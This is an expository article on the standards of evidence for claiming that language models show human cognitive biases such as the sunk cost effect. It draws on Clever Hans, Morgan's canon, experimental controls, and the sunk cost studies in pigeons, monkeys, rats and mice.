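# Standards of evidence for attributing human cognitive biases to language models

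## What it means to say that a language model has a cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated norm of good reasoning. Psychologists have documented many of them in people, often using short written problems, and in the 2020s researchers began giving the same problems to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these studies report that the models show human biases. Animal behavior researchers had already debated similar reports about pigeons, mice and monkeys, and had designed controls to distinguish a bias from something simpler. The evidence needed to justify such a report about a model depends on exactly what the report means, and a single well-known experiment is enough to distinguish the possible meanings.

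### The airline experiment

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked American college students to imagine being president of an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that conventional radar cannot detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm started selling a radar-proof plane that was much faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the plane. Another 60 students read a version in which the company had not yet spent anything on the plane. An employee suggested using the last $1 million of research funds to develop it, and the same superior rival was already on the market. Ten of these students (17%) said they would spend the money.

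Psychologists call this the sunk cost effect, which means persisting more because of past, unrecoverable investment when future costs and benefits are the same. Arkes and Blumer worried that the second group had said no because a $1 million plane sounded shoddy beside a $10 million one, so they reran that version with a price of $10 million. The answers were identical, 10 yes and 50 no. They also replaced the reader's own company with a fictional Acme Airlines. In that version, 37 of 58 students wanted to finish the plane, while 2 of 37 in another group wanted to start one.

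To run the experiment on a language model, a researcher makes each version of the story into a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The prompt contains the story, the question and an instruction to answer yes or no. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the researcher submits each prompt many times and compares the share of yes answers between the two versions. The researcher also has to make small decisions about how to present the task. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) listed "Yes" before "No" in half of its prompts and after it in the other half, because models can favor an option for its position. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) varied the introduction to a similar investment problem, so that some prompts named the psychological effect under study and others presented the task as routine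 work.

### Why the charge needs a norm

By itself, 85% against 17% is a response pattern, which means a difference in answers between experimental conditions. The term makes no claim about the cause. Calling the pattern a bias adds that something went wrong, which requires a norm to judge the answers against. Arkes and Blumer take their norm from economics. A decision should depend on future costs and benefits, and the $10 million is gone whether or not the company finishes the plane.

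Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, trace how psychologists came to use the word. In the research tradition that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began, bias means systematic deviation from the standards of probability theory and expected utility theory, which Hahn and Harris call "putative" standards. Some norms are hard to dispute. In experiments in the 1960s, people saw colored chips drawn from one of two bags and judged which bag it was. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief in light of new evidence, and people revised their beliefs less than it requires. The norm applied to Peter Wason's 1960 study of rule-guessing is easier to dispute. His subjects tried to work out the rule behind triplets of numbers, and some of them kept proposing triplets that fitted their own guess, though most subjects found the rule in the end. Psychologists counted this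 way of testing a guess as irrational because, according to Karl Popper's then-dominant philosophy of science, scientists should look for refutations.

A systematic departure from a norm may still not be enough to count as a bias. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends roughly that definition in his book *Bias*, but a critic in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises difficult cases. Someone who makes systematic mistakes in long division, or a basketball referee who always calls one kind of foul wrongly against both teams, seems bad at the job rather than biased. The critic also points out that people who once believed the sun goes around the earth were wrong but not biased, because they were fitting their beliefs to their evidence. Both objections apply to language models. A model that cannot follow the story in a test question will also depart from the norm systematically, and a model that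 gives a false answer may have made sensible use of limited information.

Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, propose three requirements for calling persistence irrational. The subject must continue because of the past investment and not because of future costs and benefits; continuing must lead to a smaller profit or a larger loss than stopping; and something must signal to the subject that continuing is a mistake. The airline story contains a clear signal, the rival plane, but it does not fully separate the past investment from future costs and benefits. In the original version, about $1 million more buys a finished $10 million plane. In the comparison version $1 million buys a $1 million plane, and in the rerun $10 million buys a $10 million plane. Nobody in the comparison groups could get the expensive plane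 for the small sum, so a reader who cared only about the future had some reason to answer the versions differently. The rival's superiority makes that reason weak, but without sales figures nobody can dismiss it entirely. Arkes and Blumer concede that their more complex stories leave room for other explanations, and they base their case on all their experiments together, some of which leave less room than this one.

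Past spending can also carry information. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may have good reason to think it will come soon, and Arkes and Blumer accept that such waiting does not purely demonstrate the sunk cost effect. *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (2021) cites McAfee and colleagues for the general point that considering sunk costs can be rational.

Anchoring and framing come up often in work on language models, and they have their own norms. Anchoring occurs when a number or item seen beforehand pulls an estimate toward it. Imperatrice and colleagues describe an experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues in which the mean criminal sentence was 5.28 months after a dice total of 3 and 7.81 months after a total of 9, although dice have no bearing on what an offender deserves.

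Framing is a change in choice when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, such as 200 of 600 people saved or 400 of 600 dead. In the classic human result, as Imperatrice and colleagues report it, 72% of people preferred a certain outcome to a gamble under the gain wording and 22% did under the loss wording. The norm is that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

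Given a stretch of text, a language model computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation. The probabilities come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the predictions fit a very large body of writing. That writing includes psychology, which, as Bose observes, contains detailed descriptions of the experiments that researchers now run on the models, along with the expected results. A model could therefore answer the airline question as the students did because its training text reported their answers.

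Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with suitable responses. It turns a text predictor into a model that follows directions, but it can also change the behavior under study. Imperatrice and colleagues cite 2024 work by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction tuning increased susceptibility to some decision biases.

When a model produces the next word, it can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context window, which is the text it can take into account. The $10 million exists for the model only as a sentence in that text. The same was true for the students, who filled in a questionnaire and had lost nothing, but they had a lifetime's experience of paying for things and regretting it. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, its context window can also hold a record of its own earlier actions,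 and the past investment can then be one the model actually made.

The choice of the next word normally involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero the software always takes the most probable word, and higher values give the other words a greater chance. Bose used 0.7 so that repeated runs would differ. A hundred runs of a prompt measure how strongly one model leans toward one answer to one piece of text, so they are not equivalent to a hundred subjects. Arkes and Blumer, by contrast, had 108 different people answer the two airline questions, one question each. Imperatrice and colleagues acknowledge that their 250 repetitions of a prompt provide evidence about that prompt and very little about the wider class of problems it represents.

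### Three claims in one sentence

Bose's paper starts by distinguishing between producing the response pattern of a human bias and having the bias. What it means to have a bias is also ambiguous, so "the model shows the sunk cost effect" can express any of three claims. The pattern claim is that the model's answers differ between conditions as people's do. The disposition claim is that the model has a stable tendency that appears in new situations. The cause claim is that the tendency has a similar cause in the model and in people.

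For the airline story, the pattern claim predicts more yes answers when money has already been spent. To test this, researchers must decide what to count. Imperatrice and colleagues gave the original Arkes and Blumer task and an edited version to Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. All 2,000 answers rejected investing, with or without earlier spending. Yet earlier spending raised the average probability of investing from 1% to between 6 and 7% in the original wording, depending on the order of the options, and from zero to about 9% in the edited version. Jev therefore shows a small effect if researchers compare probabilities, but none if they count answers.

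The size of a bias matters as well as its direction. The students' gap was 69 percentage points, while Bose uses a human figure of about 35 points, taken from a wider literature. For gpt-oss-120B, an openly downloadable OpenAI model, Bose found a gap of no more than 2 points in any condition. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports positive sunk cost differences on its own measure for six recent models, from 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 15.0 for Opus 5. These results do not contradict one another, since the models and tasks differ, but "language models show the sunk cost effect" summarizes them poorly.

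The disposition claim predicts much more, because a model with a standing tendency to honor sunk costs should also favor finishing a half-dug well or a failing translation project, in scenarios that appear in no textbook. It should do so even when the wording changes and nothing in the prompt hints at a psychology experiment. Arkes and Blumer gathered similarly broad evidence for people. In one study, a university theater randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay full price or one of two discounted prices. Over the first half of the season, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups, but the difference disappeared in the second half. Because the studies used different subjects, they support a tendency in people generally, not in any one person.

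A yes to the airline question does not guarantee that kind of breadth, as Jev's answers on framing show. In the original problem, the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by about 34 points, the same direction as in people. In an edited problem with the same structure, it lowered that probability by about 11 points. Someone who tested only the original would have reported a human-like shift and wrongly expected it in the edited problem. Similarly, an unbiased answer to one problem does not guarantee unbiased answers to others. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The combination can never be more probable than the occupation alone. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 responses and an edited one incorrectly in all 500.

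Even if a model did persist in every new story, the cause claim would still be open. Arkes and Blumer trace the human effect to a wish not to appear wasteful, and they think that cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of a conflict between one's acts and attitudes, adds little to the explanation. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists other candidates from the literature, including how near to completion a project seems and how far people feel accountable for having started it. The airline story includes both factors, since the plane is 90% finished and the reader is cast as the president who funded it. So the cause claim predicts that a model should answer yes less often when someone else's company is at stake, as the students did, from 85% to 64%. A model that showed this drop would be a better candidate but not a proven one, because writing about human decisions contains the same patterns,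 and a model could have learned from it that people tend to finish what is nearly done. The model would then have a stable disposition without anything inside it that works like an aversion to waste.

Asking the model to explain its choice does not settle the matter either. In *Heuristics and Biases in AI Decision-Making* (2024), Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, had to choose between staying at a gambling table where it had supposedly lost money and moving to another. It stayed, giving as a reason "I have already invested $500 in chips". People have written that kind of thing often enough for a text predictor to produce it. In another answer from the same experiment, Llama 3.1 calculated the average value of a coin flip as $100, then chose the flip over a certain $100 because, it said, the flip was worth more. The calculation gave both options the same value, so it did not produce that choice.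 Bose, discussing a different experiment, calls such output "a generated explanation, not a window onto mechanism".

The cause of a bias can be uncertain in humans too. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups of students to rate the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already spent the money put it at 41% on average and the others at 34%. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate encouraged people to keep investing or resulted from their decision to do so.

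## How animal researchers rule out simpler explanations

Researchers cannot ask an animal why it made a choice, so they have to infer the cause from its behavior, usually by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the behavior changes too. Much of their caution goes back to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people questioning him.

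### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse named Hans became famous in Berlin for answering questions by tapping his forefoot. His owner, Mr. von Osten, had taught him for years, and Hans appeared to do arithmetic, spell words, recognize musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. Hans also answered other people's questions when von Osten was away, which made a trick seem unlikely. That September a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for the signals that animal trainers use and found none.

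The psychologist Carl Stumpf began a longer investigation that autumn, and his colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, reasoned that a horse able to read or calculate should succeed even when nobody present knew the answer. When shown cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped correctly in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of the 49 trials in which only Hans could see the card. In one series, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten could not see, then tapped 8 once von Osten knew the card. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that fatigue or an unfamiliar routine could not explain the failures.

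To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. He did better at first on the calendar test, naming 4 of 14 weekdays correctly, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew the weekdays of those four dates. When Pfungst chose more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out either, Hans failed.

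Von Osten believed that Hans could hear a question even when the questioner only spoke it inwardly. He tested this by blocking the sound with ear-muffs or a placard. Hans answered wrongly in 19 of the 20 trials in which von Osten thought he had blocked the sound, and correctly in all 28 trials in which he thought he had not. These results fit the theory almost perfectly, but when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans gave some correct answers with the sound supposedly blocked. Hans also did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even silently. Pfungst attributed the earlier results to von Osten's expectations.

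When Hans wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he certainly could not. Pfungst then watched von Osten and found the cues the horse was using. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began tapping. When he reached the expected number, their heads jerked up slightly, and he stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this, and Pfungst found that he had been doing it himself.

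Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20 taps, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14. Stooping to write a note was enough to start the horse tapping. Pfungst later took the horse's part in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two of them made the same kind of involuntary movement, seldom as large as a millimeter.

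### Morgan's canon and its critics

Pfungst had replaced an explanation based on reasoning with one based on a learned reaction to a movement. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule for such choices in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). The rule, which psychologists call Morgan's canon, is that nobody may attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's dog learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the trick began as an accident, though someone who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches.

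Morgan based the rule on evolution. People know only their own minds directly, so they interpret animals by analogy with themselves. But evolution could have developed each faculty to a different degree in each species. A dog might surpass people in one faculty, fall short in another and lack a third. So even if a person would solve a problem by reasoning, that is no evidence that a dog did.

Morgan wrote that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", though many later readers have taken his canon to mean that the simplest explanation is best. He pointed out that a sudden crack in the earth's crust would be a simpler explanation of the Colorado canyon than long erosion by a river. In the 1903 edition, he also added an exception that lets researchers appeal to higher processes if they already have independent evidence that the animal has them.

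Critics object that it is often unclear which explanation is simpler or "lower". In practice, the "lower" explanation is usually associative learning, in which an animal comes to connect two events, such as a bell and food, or repeats an action that was rewarded. One could instead count the mental processes or the evolutionary changes each explanation requires, but these counts can conflict. Explaining chimpanzees' behavior by both associative learning and a human-like grasp of causes involves more mental processes than explaining it by association alone. But it may require fewer evolutionary changes, because chimpanzees and humans are close relatives and could have inherited the ability to understand causes from a common ancestor.

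A common defense of treating associative learning as the first guess is that it occurs in so many species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich's reply that if researchers credit association whenever the data permit it, association will look widespread partly because of that habit. Associative and cognitive explanations may also be compatible, since an animal could learn about a cause by association and then use the information in a more sophisticated way.

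The canon also guards only against crediting animals with abilities they lack. Researchers can make the opposite mistake and deny an animal an ability it has, which some philosophers call anthropectomy. Harry Harlow gave monkeys a long series of problems, each requiring them to learn which of two objects earned a reward. The monkeys became faster at learning new problems, while rats tested in a similar way barely improved. But rats see poorly compared with monkeys, and when Slotnick and Katz used odors instead of objects, the rats improved almost as much as the monkeys had. Zentall (2023), in *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, uses this case to argue that a test must suit the animal's senses, way of responding and motivation before a failure is strong evidence that the animal lacks the ability.

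*The hidden side of animal cognition research* (Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, 2021) surveyed 210 researchers, and about 70% agreed at least somewhat that Morgan's canon matters when interpreting results. Some had reservations, including one who thought it often increased bias. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* proposes using simplicity only to generate hypotheses to test, not to choose between them. That seems right for a case like Clever Hans, where Pfungst favored the movement explanation because he found the movement and used it to control the horse, not because the explanation was simpler.

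### Six controls

Researchers use different controls against different rival explanations. The six below are especially relevant to claims about bias.

| Control | Rival explanation it excludes | How researchers run it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test | The animal is following cues from someone who knows the expected answer | Keep the answer from everyone present, and alternate with ordinary trials | Cues in the materials or surroundings |
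| Transfer test | The animal has memorized responses to particular items | Pose the same problem with new items | How far the ability extends and what produces it |
| Matched control | Something that accompanies the supposed cause is responsible | Add a condition identical except for the supposed cause | Differences that nobody noticed |
| Counterbalancing | The animal simply likes one color, side or number | Give every item each role equally often | Abilities that a strong preference hides |
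| Selection check | The compared groups of trials differed from the start | Compare the groups on conditions that came before the supposed cause | Differences that nobody recorded |
| Norm check | The behavior makes sense given what the animal knows | Work out the best choice from the animal's own experience | Why the animal departs from it |

Pfungst's number cards were a blind test, and the calendar episode shows how easily such a test can be compromised. The questioner did not know the dates, but the keeper did. An animal's failure on a blind test also does not identify the cue it had been using. Pfungst needed the blinders and many hours of watching to find the cue.

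Zentall and Hogan trained pigeons with a circle and a plus sign. Some birds earned food by choosing the shape that matched a sample, others by choosing the one that did not. The birds might have learned only what to peck after each particular shape, roughly as the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed. To test this, they ran a transfer test in which all the birds switched to red and green. Half kept their old rule and half had to learn the opposite one. The birds that kept their rule learned the color problem faster, although the colors were new to the task for both groups. General practice at pecking for food cannot explain the difference, because every bird had that practice. The pigeons had learned something about sameness, though the result does not show how they represent it.

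Work on directed forgetting, which Zentall also reviews, illustrates the matched control. People remember an item less well after being told to forget it. To look for the same effect in pigeons, researchers showed a bird a red or green light and then, during a delay, a pattern of lines. Vertical lines meant a memory test was coming, in which the bird earned food by choosing the color it had just seen, and horizontal lines meant no test. When the researchers occasionally tested the birds after horizontal lines anyway, accuracy fell substantially.

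The horizontal lines also meant that no food was coming, so the birds may have lost interest rather than forgotten the color on cue. In an improved version, the "forget" signal led to another choice that could earn food without any memory of the first color. Food was then possible after either signal, and the drop in accuracy generally disappeared.

Counterbalancing controls for preferences unrelated to the question being tested. A sixth of Hans's wrong answers to Pfungst were 3, so a correct 3 was weak evidence that he knew the answer. A later pigeon experiment avoided this problem by rotating four colors. The birds saw a red sample with red and yellow as the choices, yellow with yellow and green, green with green and blue, and blue with blue and red. Each color was correct on some trials and wrong on others, so a bird that just liked red would gain nothing overall. In test trials, the experimenters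 replaced one of the two choices with a color the bird had not seen alongside that sample. The results showed that birds trained to match had learned to pick the matching color, while birds trained to mismatch had learned to avoid it.

Random assignment usually makes the compared groups similar at the start. When researchers instead sort trials afterward, often by what the animal did, the groups may already have differed, and the researchers need to check for this. In sunk cost studies, for example, the trials in which an animal has already waited a long time may be those in which it wanted the reward most.

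Pfungst's trials with his first blinders show how much sorting can affect a result. The blinders were too small, and Hans struggled to see around them. Pfungst sorted the 108 trials by whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 24% of the 25 trials in which he had not, 82% of the 44 in which he had, and 72% of the 39 that were undecided. Von Osten counted undecided trials as ones in which the horse could not see. Counted that way, Hans would have been right in about 53% of his "unseen" trials, and sight would have seemed unnecessary. The high score in the undecided group suggests that he was often managing to look. Pfungst did not run a full selection check, which would also compare the groups on conditions such as the time of day, since Hans became less accurate toward evening.

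Checking what counts as a good choice matters most for claims about bias, because an animal that departs from the experimenter's standard may know something relevant. Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. Clayton and Dickinson found that the birds do not search for perishable food, such as worms, once it has had time to spoil. An observer who counted every neglected worm as a memory failure would be treating good decisions as errors. The same check applies to Zentall's report that pigeons, like unskilled human gamblers, prefer a suboptimal option. This preference, like persistence after a sunk cost, is a mistake only if the birds get less food as a result and could have learned that they do. Even then, the pigeons might choose badly for a different reason than the gamblers do.

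### Comparing rival explanations

Each of these controls rules out only some simpler explanations, so an experiment can pass one and still mislead. A pigeon could succeed with new colors by watching the experimenter, or pass a blind test because it prefers red. A control can also remove the conditions that an ability needs, as may have happened in the improved directed forgetting experiments. Their results made it reasonable to conclude that pigeons do not forget on cue, but Roper, Kaiser and Zentall noticed that people in such experiments usually have a list to learn. An instruction to forget one item gives people time to rehearse the others, whereas the pigeons had nothing else to rehearse.

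Researchers used a large or small circle as the "forget" signal and trained the birds to remember its size. In surprise tests of memory for the original color, the birds were less accurate after this signal than after a "remember" signal, even with motivation controlled. The matched control had exposed a flaw in the early experiments, but it was premature to conclude from it that the birds did not forget on cue.

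Repeating a study is a limited check on its result. Nearly 90% of the researchers surveyed by Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton thought replication was important, and almost 80% disagreed that their field does enough of it. But when a replication fails, researchers can often attribute the failure to some difference in the setting. Studies without clear effects may also stay unpublished, which would make the successful ones look more dependable than they are.

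Researchers learn more by testing conditions in which the rival explanations predict different results. Hans's admirers had noticed that he tapped faster when the answer was a large number, and they took this as a sign of intelligence. Pfungst suspected that Hans was responding to von Osten, who leaned further forward when he expected a long count. Both explanations predict faster tapping for large numbers, so Pfungst repeatedly asked for 20 and leaned further forward halfway through the count. In 31 of 34 trials Hans sped up at that point, although the number had not changed. When Pfungst counted aloud quickly but leaned only slightly, Hans did not speed up.

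Explanations are harder to tell apart when one of them can be adjusted to fit any result. Researchers have argued for decades over whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know, or follow learned rules about how others behave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call accept that both accounts fit the existing experiments. They favor the first because it explains all the results with one idea, while the second needs a new rule for each experiment. Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers add that the rules "predict" findings only after someone has discovered them. This is a good reason to prefer an account that yields predictions before the experiments are run, but it does not prove that account true.

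Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend that researchers examine an animal's errors, limits and biases as well as its successes, because two mechanisms that produce the same successes often fail in different ways. Hans's mistakes are a good example. In the first half of Pfungst's trials, Hans gave the number 1 correctly only 49% of the time and the number 3 correctly 89% of the time. A horse that could count would have no obvious reason to find 1 harder than 3. In the second half Hans reached 92% for both, and Pfungst attributed the improvement to his own practice as a questioner. When Pfungst played the horse in the laboratory and read people's head movements, he too had trouble with 1 and with large numbers, and he was often off by a single tap.

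## The dispute over sunk costs in mice, rats and monkeys

Biologists once reported that wild animals, like people, persist with something because of the effort they have already put into it. They called this the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept funding even though they knew it would lose money. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed these reports in their 1999 paper *The Sunk Cost and Concorde Effects* and found no clear case of the fallacy. Future costs and benefits explained the behavior in each report as well as past investment did. For example, a bird may defend older chicks more fiercely than younger ones because it has put more work into them, or because they are more likely to survive.

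Arkes and Ayton suspected that people were more prone to the sunk cost fallacy than animals because people learn the rule "don't waste" and apply it too widely, while animals form fewer such rules and respond more directly to available rewards. Laboratory researchers then looked for the effect in tasks where they could set the future costs.

### Pigeons and hidden workloads

Fujimaki and Sakagami describe an influential experiment from 2005, in which Navarro and Fantino gave pigeons one key to peck for food and another that skipped to a new trial. Half the trials required 10 pecks, a quarter required 40, an eighth 80 and an eighth 160, so a new trial required 45 pecks on average. If 10 pecks brought no food, the bird was in one of the longer trials and needed another 70 pecks on average, so the best policy was to escape at that point. A bird that always did so would need only about 21 pecks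 per meal, because it would go through an average of two 10-peck trials and peck the escape key once.

In one condition the food key changed color after 10, 40 and 80 pecks, and all the birds escaped after the first 10. When the color stayed the same, three of the four kept pecking.

Without the color change, a bird has to keep track of its own pecks. After nine pecks there is an even chance that the next one will bring food, but after ten the food is at least 30 pecks away. A bird that cannot tell nine pecks from eleven may abandon a trial that is almost finished, and it can find out whether food is near only by continuing. Persisting can therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty, particularly when a few extra pecks take little effort. In later studies, pigeons and rats persisted less when finishing took much more work than starting again. Yáñez, Bouzas and Orduña reported in 2017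 that their rats behaved optimally.

Fujimaki and Sakagami noticed a mismatch between the pigeon and human studies. In the airline story, the rival plane gave students a clear signal that continuing was a mistake. The pigeons that had a comparable signal all quit, and researchers had counted the persistence of pigeons without the signal as the sunk cost effect.

Fujimaki and Sakagami therefore designed a task in which the pigeons knew how many pecks each key required. The birds chose between a yellow key that required 2 pecks and a red key that required more. The experimenters set the red requirement for each bird high enough that the bird normally chose red less than 10% of the time. They then made the bird peck a red key 20 times (10 in the last experiment) before offering the choice. A preference for red then would count as a sunk cost effect, provided the bird did not also prefer red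 without the earlier pecks or after an unrelated green light.

None of four birds showed this preference in the first experiment, and one of four did in the second. In the third, three of four did, after training trials in which a long run of red pecks earned six seconds of access to food instead of three. In 48 of the 88 trials in each session, 10 red pecks and a few more had led to the longer meal, and the critical test began with the same 10 red pecks. The birds may therefore have persisted because they expected the longer meal. If so, the result does not meet Fujimaki and Sakagami's own requirement that past investment be the reason for persisting.

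### Monkeys and a moving target

*Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* (Watzek and Brosnan, 2020) reports the first test of sunk cost effects in nonhuman primates. Monkeys used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. They got a food pellet if they stayed on the target long enough, and a new trial began immediately if they lost it. Thirteen capuchins and six rhesus macaques completed the training.

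Half the test trials required one second of tracking, a quarter required five and a quarter seven, so a new trial took 3.5 seconds on average. After one second without a reward, a monkey had four or six seconds left, an average of five, and was better off letting the target escape and starting a new trial. After five seconds, it had at most two left and was better off finishing. Each monkey completed 960 trials on a plain white background and 960 in which the background turned light gray after one second and dark gray after five.

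The monkeys finished nearly all the one-second trials. For capuchins, the odds of finishing were 11 times lower in five-second trials and 19 times lower in seven-second trials. For rhesus macaques, the odds were 4 and 5.5 times lower. The changing background made both species, especially the capuchins, quit the longer trials more often, but it did not eliminate their persistence, whereas it had eliminated the pigeons'. Uncertainty about when to stop therefore explains only part of the monkeys' behavior.

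Training is another possible explanation, since the monkeys had learned the task by being rewarded for continuing to track targets for up to eight seconds. They did quit the longer trials more often as testing went on, but this leveled off with both species still finishing at least a quarter of them. The amount of training a monkey had needed also did not predict how often it finished. Watzek and Brosnan suggest that the monkeys relied on a rule of thumb that uses past effort as a guide to future value. Such a rule could work well in most situations and do little harm in this one.

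Watzek and Brosnan also compared trials with the same time left. With two seconds to go, for example, a monkey had tracked for three seconds in a five-second trial and for five seconds in a seven-second trial. For a given time left, monkeys were more likely to finish the seven-second trials, in which they had already invested more. But the gray backgrounds did not distinguish the two kinds of trial until the fifth second. After three seconds, a monkey could therefore expect to need two or four more seconds, an average of three. After five seconds without a reward, only two could remain, so the monkeys that had invested more also had reason to expect a reward sooner.

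By the same arithmetic, only some choices to continue count as mistakes. After two and a half seconds, the average time left was 3.5 seconds, the same as for a new trial, and from then on it was shorter. By the standard Watzek and Brosnan use, the monkeys were wrong to continue just after the first second, but a monkey past the middle of a long trial was right to finish it.

### Restaurant Row

Brian Sweis and colleagues (2018) used a task that always signals how much waiting time remains in *Sensitivity to "Sunk Costs" in Mice, Rats, and Humans*. A mouse or rat runs around a circuit of four feeding sites, or restaurants, each with its own flavor of food. In the offer zone at the entrance to each restaurant, the pitch of a tone indicates a delay of 1 to 30 seconds. The animal can skip the offer or accept it by moving into the wait zone, where the countdown begins. It can still leave during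 the countdown, but then it doesn't get the food. Sessions have a time limit, so waiting at one restaurant leaves less time to earn food at the others.

People did a similar task called WebSurf, in which they had 30 minutes to collect four-second videos of kittens, landscapes, dancing and bike accidents. A download bar showed the delay.

The key comparison is between two moments when an animal has the same wait left for the same food but has already waited for different lengths of time. An animal that accepts a 15-second offer and waits 5 seconds has 10 seconds left, as does one that accepts a 25-second offer and waits 15. If only the future matters, the animal should be equally likely to stay in both cases. Sweis and colleagues found that mice, rats and people were more likely to stay when they had already waited longer.

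According to an older theory of such results, work uses up energy, so food becomes more valuable to an animal the longer it has been working, and persisting could be reasonable. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, point out that hunger cannot explain why people wait for videos. Most of the 2018 team worked on this paper, in which they also reply to a more damaging objection.

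### The selection objection

In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (2021), Ott, Masset and colleagues argued that the comparison is between trials in which the animals' motivation differs. An animal's motivation varies from moment to moment, and it needs more motivation to accept a 25-second wait than a 15-second one. Animals with 10 seconds left of a long wait were therefore, on average, more motivated from the start than those with 10 seconds left of a short one. Ott and colleagues call this attrition bias, a term from clinical trials, where results can mislead if patients drop out of the treatment groups at different rates.

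They built a simple model to show that this could produce the pattern. On each trial, a simulated animal has a willingness to wait, W, measured in seconds. Its starting value, W₀, comes from a bell curve centered on 18 seconds with a standard deviation of 5. If O is the delay offered and t is the time waited so far, the animal follows these rules:

- Enter the wait zone if W₀ > O.
- During each second of waiting, W rises or falls by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds.
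- Quit if Wₜ < O − t.

O − t is the time left, and no rule makes the animal more willing to stay because of time already spent. Yet over a million simulated trials, Ott and colleagues found that the animals were more likely to stay after a longer wait, even when the time left was the same.

A simpler version shows how this happens. Suppose an animal is willing to wait either 18 or 30 seconds, equally often, and this limit stays the same until 10 seconds remain. Then something distracts the animal and the limit drops by 10 seconds.

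| Starting willingness | 15-second offer | 25-second offer |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | Accepts. Willingness drops to 8, below the 10 seconds left, so it quits | Skips |
| 30 seconds | Accepts. Willingness drops to 20, so it stays | Accepts. Willingness drops to 20, so it stays |
| Share of waiting animals that stay | 50% | 100% |

An experimenter would see animals stay half the time after waiting 5 seconds and every time after waiting 15, even though time spent doesn't affect their decisions. The difference arises because the 25-second offer screened out the trials with low willingness. A selection check would compare only the trials in which willingness started at 30 seconds. The animal always stays in those trials, so the difference disappears. Experimenters can't sort real trials this way because they can't observe willingness directly.

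Selection can also continue during the wait. Animals tend to leave when their motivation happens to fall, so trials in which it rose are overrepresented among the longest ones. Ott and colleagues argue that any such fluctuation could create an apparent sunk cost effect. They note that the monkey study has the same weakness, because Watzek and Brosnan's analysis does not account for why a monkey gave up on one trial and persisted on another of the same kind.

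### The reply

Redish and colleagues agree that the model reproduces the pattern and that longer waits select for a higher starting willingness to wait, but they deny that this selection causes the pattern.

In one simulation, the animals accepted every offer, so no trials were screened out at the entrance. This reduced the difference in starting willingness between short and long waits, but the apparent sunk cost effect was at least as large as before.

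This is less decisive than it sounds, because accepting every offer can move the screening from the entrance to the first moments of the wait without removing it. In the simplified example, an animal with 18 seconds of willingness that has to accept a 25-second offer will quit immediately. By the time 10 seconds remain, only the animals that started with 30 seconds of willingness are still waiting, and the shares that stay are again 50% and 100%.

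Redish and colleagues also ran the model with 36 combinations of its two kinds of randomness, the spread in starting willingness and the size of the changes during the wait. Selection for high starting willingness depended mainly on the spread, whereas the apparent sunk cost effect depended more on the changes during the wait. The strength of selection and the size of the effect were not linearly related across the combinations, which is good evidence against the idea that starting motivation alone produces the pattern. The result is not evidence about selection during the wait, because they measured selection only by starting willingness.

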